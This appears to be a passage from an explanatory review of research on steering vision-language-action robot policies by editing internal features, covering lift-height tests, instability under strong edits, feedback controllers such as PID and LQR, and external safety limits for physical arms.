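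If the trials were independent, a gap of 11 completed tasks would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. But both methods used just one set of features for each of six redirections, and four of the 11 came from redirecting the robot from a towel to a computer mouse. The test didn't include a random edit of equal size for comparison, and it is unclear from the study whether the trials were physical or simulated.

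This result makes it less likely that the chip test failed because edits can't change a robot's choice of object. The name edit replaces one object's name with another's and leaves the policy to find the new object in the camera image, whereas clamping "red" neurons doesn't swap names. An operator could get the same result as the name edit by changing the instruction. The other two edits would be more useful for corrections that are hard to put into words, but the researchers tested them only on the first predicted action chunk. In closed loop, the objects move across the image and the right target position changes as the arm moves, so a fixed edit would soon be out of date.

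### Using a feature to choose training data

A feature can also help change a robot's behavior through training, without any edits while the robot runs. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* describes a block in π0.5 that becomes active when the robot recovers from a failed grasp. It was active at 56 of 81 labeled recovery moments and at none of 25 successful grasps. The researchers used it to find similar moments in DROID, then trained π0.5 while ignoring the actions at those moments, about 1.4% of the total.

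To test recovery, the researchers closed the physical gripper by hand before a grasp and timed how long the policy took to reopen it. The average rose from 3.1 to 12.9 seconds over 15 trials, though the study's text gives 1.9 and 14.3 seconds for five trials. Ignoring a similar number of random actions raised the average only to 4.3 seconds. Without an induced failure, the policy completed all 20 trials, compared with 18 of 20 for a policy with ordinary training.

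The feature therefore helped the researchers find the examples that teach recovery, although in this test they used it to remove a useful skill. With this approach, they don't have to choose an edit strength, but each change requires another round of training.

### Lifting a bowl higher

Jin and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether scaling an SAE feature can adjust a motion. They edited features at layer 5 of π0.5's action expert and measured the highest point a bowl reached in two LIBERO tasks. For each task, they scaled three top-ranked features and three random ones by factors from 0 to 2, and compared each rollout with an unedited one from the same starting scene.

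An edit can visibly change the robot's motion without stopping it from finishing the task. Two features gave the clearest examples. At α = 1.5, editing feature 948 made the robot lift the bowl 6.1 cm higher on a LIBERO-Goal task, and it succeeded in all 30 trials. Editing feature 846 made it lift the bowl 7.2 cm higher on a LIBERO-Spatial task, and it succeeded in all 20.

The ranking explains little of this result, because feature 948 was picked at random. This is less surprising at layer 5 than elsewhere, because the few features in use there are active so often that amplifying even a random one can change much of the rollout. The two features also had the strongest effects among the 12 combinations of feature and task, so another feature would probably do less.

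A follow-up experiment with different SAEs gives a better idea of what to expect from a feature chosen in advance. The researchers took feature 21, which ranked highly for its activity around events, and tested it on "put the bowl on the stove" with 30 new starting scenes:

| Edit strength | Change in bowl height (95% confidence interval) | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −14.08 cm (−14.46 to −13.68) | 0 of 30 |
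| 0.5 | −0.46 cm (−0.94 to 0.04) | 29 of 30 |
| 1 | 0 | 30 of 30 |
| 1.5 | +0.95 cm (0.43 to 1.46) | 29 of 30 |
| 2 | +0.59 cm (0.09 to 1.11) | 30 of 30 |

Amplifying the feature by a factor of 1.5 raised the bowl by 0.945 cm, less than a sixth of the earlier effects, and doubling it didn't raise the bowl any further. Most of the range in the table comes from removing the feature, which made the task fail every time. A removal test alone would have shown that the feature matters a great deal for lifting, but not that amplifying it adds only about a centimetre.

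Amplifying feature 21 left the bowl 2.24 cm higher than amplifying a random feature did. If feature 21 added 0.95 cm to the unedited height, the random feature must have lowered the bowl by about 1.3 cm, so the larger figure doesn't mean a stronger lift.

The same test on a milk carton shows why a comparison with a random feature is necessary. Amplifying feature 628 lifted the carton higher than no edit did, but not as high as amplifying a random feature did (a difference of −0.40 cm, with a confidence interval from −0.83 to 0.02 cm). Amplification seems to have raised the carton whichever feature was chosen, so a comparison with no edit alone would have made feature 628 look like a lifting feature.

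### Amplifying the lift without an instruction to lift

In all of these tests, the robot's instruction required it to lift something. Jin and colleagues then gave it an unrelated instruction that didn't involve handling objects and amplified feature 21 again. Even without the edit, the robot put the bowl on the stove in 9 of 30 rollouts, presumably because the scene was familiar.

The edit lowered the bowl's average highest point by 4.12 cm (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 7.09 cm). Judging by the result at α = 0, normal lifting adds about 14 cm in this task. If the edited robot had stopped lifting the bowl in all nine of those rollouts, the average would have fallen by 9/30 × 14, or 4.2 cm. So the amplification may have disrupted lifts that would otherwise have happened. Feature 21 was also no better than random features (difference 0.59 cm, interval −1.09 to 2.34 cm).

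### Adjusting a motion and creating one

This failure may come partly from scaling, which can't amplify an inactive feature. Adding a direction or clamping a neuron avoids that limit, but a new behavior also requires the right actions in the right order. To lift a bowl, the robot has to reach the rim, close the gripper, check its grip against new images, and then raise its arm. A constant edit that promotes one part of this sequence can't produce the others. For example, when Swann and colleagues added the feature for carrying an object, the robot moved to the destination with an empty gripper.

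Adjusting a motion is easier because the policy still uses the instruction and camera images to carry out the task. The edit only has to shift one property, such as height, by an amount the policy can tolerate.

Edits that produced a different complete task instead changed which object or task the policy pursued, by altering the object's name or the activations at the instruction's positions, and left the policy to work out the movements. In each case, the robot could already do the other task. The UR5's training data likewise included 25 demonstrations of low paths. None of these experiments shows an edit producing a skill that the policy hadn't learned. A direct test would leave the low demonstrations out of the training data and check whether editing the "low" neurons still lowers the arm.

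## Strong edits, unstable motion and the limits of safe use

The lift experiments showed that a policy can still finish its task under some edits. Whether it does depends on the edit's strength, duration and timing. On a physical robot, how the policy fails also matters, because an arm that stops is less dangerous than one that swings.

### From normal performance to collapse

Jin and colleagues varied the edit strength α between 0 and 1 at four layers of π0.5's action expert, using LIBERO-10. At every layer, success rose as α increased, from collapse at 0 to the normal rate at 1. Most of the rise came within a narrow range of α, so a small change in strength could determine whether the robot succeeded.

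This can happen even when the robot's motion changes gradually. Suppose that suppressing a feature makes the gripper miss the rim of a bowl by 4 × (1 − α) cm, and that a grasp works only if the miss is under 1 cm. At α = 0.8 the gripper misses by 0.8 cm and every grasp works, but at α = 0.7 it misses by 1.2 cm and every grasp fails.

The range in which success collapses also varies between features, so a strength that is safe for one may be far too strong for another. Halving feature 21, from the bowl-lifting test, left 29 of 30 rollouts successful. Its collapse therefore came below α = 0.5. At layer 11, reducing other features less, to α = 0.7, lowered success by about 25 points. One reason is that α multiplies the feature's current score, so the same α is a larger edit for a more active feature. With a direction of length 1, α = 0.5 moves the activation by 1 if the score is 2, but by 20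 if the score is 40.

The same problem appears in world-action models, policies built on video generators that predict future camera images as well as actions. Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, added random noise to the camera images of one such model, Cosmos-Policy, and tried to undo the damage with an edit. They recorded activations for clean and noisy images, averaged the differences, and added the result to the activations at strength γ. These are the success rates over five LIBERO-10 tasks, with two of the tasks shown separately:

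| Strength γ | Average of five tasks | Task 4 | Task 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.6% | 10% | 37% |
| 0.05 | 50.8% | 27% | 57% |
| 0.1 | 67.4% | 80% | 77% |
| 0.15 | 32.6% | 80% | 13% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The robot completes no tasks at twice the best edit strength. At γ = 0.15, the success rate on task 4 still matched its highest level, while the rate on task 6 had fallen far below its unedited level. A researcher who tuned the strength on task 4 alone would have missed this drop.

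### How long the edit lasts, and when

To study duration and timing, Jin and colleagues removed features from layer 17 of π0.5's action expert for only part of a rollout. They tested 12 tasks, three from each LIBERO suite, with one highly ranked feature per task and 15 starting scenes in which the unedited policy had succeeded. The table shows the average success rate and three of the tasks:

| When the feature was removed | All 12 tasks | LIBERO-Spatial, task 1 | LIBERO-Goal, task 5 | LIBERO-Goal, task 7 |
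|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 10 steps | 83.9% | 53.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Last 30 steps | 71.1% | 46.7% | 40.0% | 93.3% |
| An earlier 30 steps | 58.3% | 0% | 80.0% | 26.7% |
| Whole rollout | 16.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random feature, last 30 steps | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Longer removals did more harm on average. When removal lasted the whole rollout, the average success rate was 16.7%, with two tasks succeeding in all 15 scenes and the other ten failing in all 15.

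The most sensitive moment differs between tasks. The earlier removal did more damage than the one at the end in six tasks and less in two, with no difference in the other four. The researchers chose the earlier period because the feature was most active then, so the earlier removal was probably also a larger edit, and timing alone may not explain the differences.

The results for the last 10 and 30 steps may look better because the robot had time to recover after the edit ended. The "last" steps are counted back from the point where the unedited robot finished in the same scene, and the edit stopped there even if the edited robot had not finished. On a task that normally takes 97 steps and has a limit of 220, the robot would have 123 unedited steps left for another attempt.

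Removing a random feature also lowered success, mostly because of one LIBERO-10 task, on which the policy succeeded in only 4 of 15 scenes. Success on the other 11 tasks averaged 97.6%. The removed feature may matter for the LIBERO-10 task, or the policy may be unreliable on that task even without an edit. The researchers selected scenes where the policy had succeeded once, which doesn't guarantee that it would succeed again. Repeating the unedited rollouts would help show which explanation is right.

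### When the arm becomes unstable

When an edit goes wrong, OpenVLA often stalls harmlessly, but π0.5 can move violently. In one of Jin and colleagues' simulated examples, the robot had to pick up a black bowl next to a ramekin and put it on a plate. Without an edit, it finished in 97 steps. When they removed feature 980 at layer 17 of the action expert, the arm's path became unstable, and the rollout ran to the 220-step time limit.

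They warn that a slightly excessive edit could cause the same instability on a physical robot. The warning is reasonable, but the sweep of edit strengths measured only task success, so it doesn't show at what strength the motion becomes dangerous. The arm might start to jerk while it still completes its task, or only after its success rate has collapsed. Jin and colleagues checked for instability when they amplified feature 21 by 50%, and found no reliable increase.

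To find a safe range of edit strengths, researchers would need to record the arm's top speed, acceleration and contact force at each strength. They would also need to look at the worst rollout, because one violent swing can injure someone even if the average motion is smooth.

A smooth movement in the intended direction can be dangerous too. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) used neuron clamping to make OpenVLA move its simulated arm higher. The task was to put a mug in a microwave and close the door. Without an edit, the arm stayed too low to place the mug correctly. With a fixed edit, it rose so far that it hit the top of the microwave, although the edit would have counted as a success if judged by height alone.

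### Scaling features on a physical arm

Jin and colleagues also scaled SAE features on a physical robot, one arm of a Mobile ALOHA. They used the setup with red and yellow chips described earlier, but this time the instruction named a color and they edited π0.5's action expert. They measured the gripper's distance from the cluster named in the instruction.

The effect was strongest at layer 17, the expert's last layer, where stronger suppression of the selected feature left the gripper farther from the right chips. Results at earlier layers were noisier.

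The test shows that editing a feature can make a physical robot worse at following an instruction. It doesn't show that the robot chose the yellow chips, because the arm could also have ended up farther from the red ones by stopping short or drifting to one side. Jin and colleagues say that reliable control over which color the arm approaches remains future work.

The researchers limited the range of α in all hardware trials because strong edits had caused collapse in simulation and could make the physical arm move in large motions, endangering the robot and people nearby. The precaution was sensible, but it didn't establish that the range was safe. A few trials without an accident can't rule out rare violent movements, and the limit might not suit another feature, task or robot.

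### How long the arm follows a bad chunk

Switching off an edit doesn't immediately stop its effects. The Mobile ALOHA arm carries out all 50 actions of a chunk before π0.5 receives a new image, which takes about 1.67 seconds at 30 actions per second. If an edit spoils a chunk, the rest of that chunk still runs after the researcher switches off the hook. A 300-step rollout has only six chunks, so the policy has only six chances to react.

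An arm moving at 25 cm per second would travel about 42 cm in 1.67 seconds. The tabletop in this experiment was about 34 cm deep and 76 cm wide, so the arm could cross it from front to back before the policy received its next observation.

Running fewer actions from each chunk would shorten this exposure. If the robot used only the first 10 of the 50, it would get a new prediction every third of a second, but the policy would have to run five times as often. A new prediction helps only if the policy can correct the error, and the next chunk may be just as bad if the edit is still on.

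A separate program can react much sooner. In Jin and colleagues' setup, the policy runs on a server, and a client program sends the actions to the arm. The client could check each action before sending it and discard the rest of a dangerous chunk. At 30 actions per second, it could check every 33 milliseconds.

### Making the smallest edit that reaches a target

One way to reduce the risk is to edit only when necessary, and only as much as necessary. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, start by training a linear observer, a simple model that estimates some property of the robot's behavior from an activation:

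ξ̂ = W · x + b

Here x is the activation averaged over all tokens, W is a learned list of weights and b is a learned offset. The property ξ could be the height of a lift or the choice between two objects.

The researchers then choose an acceptable range, from ξ_min to ξ_max. If the estimate is already inside it, they leave the activation alone. If the estimate is too high, they add

u = (ξ_max − ξ̂) · W/‖W‖²

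to every token. If it is too low, they use ξ_min instead of ξ_max. This is the smallest change that moves the estimate to the edge of the range.

For example, let W = (3, 4), b = 0 and x = (2, 1). The estimate is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. If the highest acceptable value is 5, the edit is

u = (5 − 10) × (3, 4)/25 = (−0.6, −0.8)

The new activation is (1.4, 0.2), and the new estimate is 4.2 + 0.8 = 5. If the original estimate had been 6, the edit would have been a fifth as large. A fixed edit would have made the same change in both cases.

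Buurmeijer and colleagues tested the method on π0.5 in LIBERO and on a physical arm. They compared it with changing the instruction and with the neuron clamping introduced by Häon and colleagues. The table shows how often the robot made the preferred choice:

| Test | Preferred choice | No edit | Changed instruction | Clamped neurons | Smallest edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine bottle, simulated | grasp it at the base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
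| Mug of coffee, physical | grasp it by the handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Object for a blender, physical | banana instead of a metal fork | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Bowl for an oven, physical | glass instead of plastic | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

The smallest edit did best in all four tests and increased computing time by about 1%. The physical results are based on 50 rollouts for each method and task, more than in most hardware tests of feature edits.

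These results are still far from what a safety system would need. With the coffee mug, the arm grasped the rim in 13 of 50 rollouts, which puts a gripper finger in the coffee. Even 50 correct choices out of 50 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. In the blender and oven tests, success meant handling the chosen object, and the researchers didn't check whether the robot completed the whole task. They also trained the observers on unedited rollouts from these experiments, so the results may not carry over to a different kitchen.

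The formula guarantees only that the observer's estimate ends up inside the range. The robot's behavior may still fall outside it, because the observer can be wrong and later layers can respond unexpectedly. Buurmeijer and colleagues state that the method does not guarantee safety and could be combined with filters on the robot's actions.

### Adjusting the strength during the rollout

Another approach is to measure the robot's behavior and adjust the edit as it moves. After seeing fixed edits reduce OpenVLA's success to as little as 1.8%, Babu and colleagues tried a PID controller, a standard method in engineering. At each step, the controller calculates the error e, which is the desired value minus the current one, and sets the strength to

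α = K_P · e + K_I · (sum of errors so far) + K_D · (change in e since the last step)

The three constants K set how strongly the controller reacts to each term. Suppose the arm should be at 40 cm and is at 30 cm. With K_P = 0.5 and the other constants at zero, α is 5. Once the arm reaches 38 cm, α falls to 1. The second term strengthens the edit if the arm stays too low for a long time, and the third can weaken it as the arm approaches the target, so that the arm doesn't overshoot.

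Babu and colleagues report that this kept success close to the unedited rate of 71.4%. They then trained a second controller by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for both steering and completing the task. Its success rate was 73.9% when steering height and 76.1% when steering speed. It may have done better than the unedited policy because the task reward meant it could learn edits that help complete the task. Training a controller only to complete the task would show how much of the gain comes from steering.

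Both controllers measure the arm, so they can respond when an edit has more effect than intended. But the PID controller only reacts to errors that have already happened, and it doesn't account for the microwave unless the measurement includes it. It also applies the same strength to all ten neurons, which the researchers selected using words for six directions, including both "up" and "down", so it's not obvious why increasing them all together should raise the arm.

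### Correcting activations as they drift

Hong and colleagues' method, WA-LQR, measures activations instead of the arm. It is based on the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), which engineers normally use to keep a machine close to a desired state over time, such as keeping a drone level. In WA-LQR, the layers of a world-action model take the place of time steps. The controller is designed to keep activations near their values for undisturbed inputs without making large edits.

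The full activations are too large for this calculation, so the researchers first compress them to 64 numbers that preserve most of the difference between normal and disturbed inputs. If δz is the distance from the target at one layer and δu is the edit, the method minimizes the sum over all layers of

δzᵀQδz + δuᵀRδu

The first term penalizes distance from the target, and the second penalizes large edits. The matrices Q and R set the balance between them. To predict how an edit will affect the next layer, the method uses a linear approximation:

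δz(next layer) = A · δz + B · δu

The solution is a correction proportional to the error:

u = K · (β* − v · z) · v

Here z is the compressed activation, v is the direction that separates normal from disturbed inputs, β* is the target value along it, and K is a matrix the calculation provides.

With one number and one layer, the trade-off is easy to see. Suppose the activation is 10 units from its target, and an edit of size u reduces the distance to 10 − u. If the method minimizes

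q(10 − u)² + ru²

the best edit is u = 10q/(q + r). With q = r = 1, it corrects half of the error. If we raise the penalty on edits to r = 9, it corrects only a tenth. If the activation is already at its target, there is no edit.

WA-LQR also weakens its edits as the rollout continues, by raising the penalty r with each action chunk. It corrects any distance from the target, whereas Buurmeijer and colleagues' method does nothing within an acceptable range. WA-LQR's edits will therefore often be small but rarely zero.

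Hong and colleagues compared WA-LQR with the fixed edit on three world-action models in LIBERO-10. They disturbed the policies by turning the camera, moving the gripper's starting position or adding noise to the images:

| Policy | Disturbance | No edit | Fixed edit | WA-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Policy | camera angle | 46.0% | 49.3% | 59.3% |
| Cosmos-Policy | gripper position | 61.3% | 63.3% | 72.7% |
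| Cosmos-Policy | image noise | 26.7% | 67.3% | 58.7% |
| DiT4DiT | gripper position | 65.7% | 65.8% | 71.7% |
| DiT4DiT | image noise | 15.6% | 43.3% | 48.9% |
| LingBot-VA | camera angle | 48.0% | 41.0% | 51.0% |
| LingBot-VA | gripper position | 72.0% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| LingBot-VA | image noise | 59.0% | 38.0% | 56.0% |

WA-LQR helped Cosmos-Policy with all three disturbances, though the fixed edit did better against image noise. The gains for camera angle and gripper position are each a little over two standard errors if the rollouts are independent, so they are probably real but could be much smaller than measured. Neither method clearly improved LingBot-VA. WA-LQR's feedback was useful there mainly because it did less damage, lowering success under image noise by 3 points, compared with 21 for the fixed edit.

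WA-LQR still requires choosing a strength, because it has its own setting for how far to move the target. The researchers searched for settings that worked well. Their detailed sweep covers only the fixed edit, so it can't show whether WA-LQR has a wider safe range.

### When a straight direction isn't enough

The methods of Buurmeijer and Hong both assume that a property corresponds to a straight direction in the activations. Hong and colleagues tested this before steering. They compressed the activations to three numbers and looked for a plane with normal inputs on one side and disturbed inputs on the other. They found good separation for many tasks in Cosmos-Policy and DiT4DiT but little in LingBot-VA, the policy that steering failed to improve. Across tasks and models, steering tended to help more where separation was better. This check needs recordings but no edited rollouts, so it could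 help researchers avoid risky tests of edits that are unlikely to work.

Evidence is mixed on how separable OpenVLA's action-related features are. In their conference abstract, Buurmeijer and colleagues say these features are poorly separable, whereas π0.5's are easy to recover. In the longer text, they report that linear observers find useful information in both policies. This discrepancy may be partly because, in every policy they tested, observers estimated the robot's current state much better than its next action. OpenVLA might therefore represent where the gripper is in a simple way, but not where it is about to go. The closed-loop steering tests used only π0.5, so they don't show whether the method would work on OpenVLA.

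### Which limits have to lie outside the policy

All of these methods limit changes to activations. Jin and colleagues restrict α, Babu and colleagues keep it between 0 and 20, and WA-LQR penalizes large edits. These limits don't directly limit the robot's motion, because the same edit can produce different movements in different situations. Suppose an edit turns the arm's base joint by an extra 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees. The gripper moves an extra 3 cm if it is 30 cm from the joint, but 8 cm if the arm is stretched out to 80 cm.

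Buurmeijer and colleagues' lifting test compares the two kinds of limit directly. π0.5 had to lift objects by no more than 10 cm in one condition and by at least 20 cm in another. Editing activations made the robot comply much more often while keeping task success high. Action clipping, which changes the commanded movement whenever it would break the limit, did the same. The minimum height needed an extra margin of 4 cm, because the arm can rise only a little in each step and had to start early. For a simple height limit, editing the policy's activations was unnecessary.

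Filtering the policy's own outputs worked badly. The researchers generated up to 100 action chunks at a time and ran one that met the height limit, if any did. The robot still complied in fewer than 10% of rollouts, and computing time rose by 583%. This kind of filter can't enforce a limit if the policy almost never generates a suitable movement.

In a setting where a mistake could injure someone, at least four protections should therefore work independently of the policy and of any edit:

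- **Speed:** the robot's controller slows down or rejects any command that would move the arm too fast.
- **Force:** the controller stops the arm when a sensor detects that it is pushing too hard. Jin and colleagues' policy has no direct measurement of force among its inputs.
- **Workspace:** the controller rejects movements that would take any part of the arm outside a permitted area.
- **Emergency stop:** a person can stop the robot even if the computer running the policy has frozen.

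ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, has one part for the robot and another for the application and cell in which it works. This division makes sense because the right limits depend on the arm, what it is holding and who can reach it.

External limits can't catch every mistake. A robot that slowly and gently puts a metal fork in a blender stays within all four limits. Preventing that requires something that can tell a fork from a banana, and an activation edit might help with this. Stopping can also be unsafe. A robot supporting a patient can't just let go, and a car that stops in a fast lane may cause a crash. Such systems need a planned way to reach a safe state.

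Jin, Babu, Buurmeijer, Hong and their colleagues tested feature edits in simulation or on laboratory arms, not in a working hospital, factory or vehicle. Evidence for use in those settings would require far more rollouts. If a violent movement never occurs in n independent rollouts, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Showing that it happens less than once in 1,000 rollouts would therefore take about 3,000 rollouts without one. At the pace estimated earlier for the chip test, those rollouts would take more than 60 hours for a single feature at a single strength.
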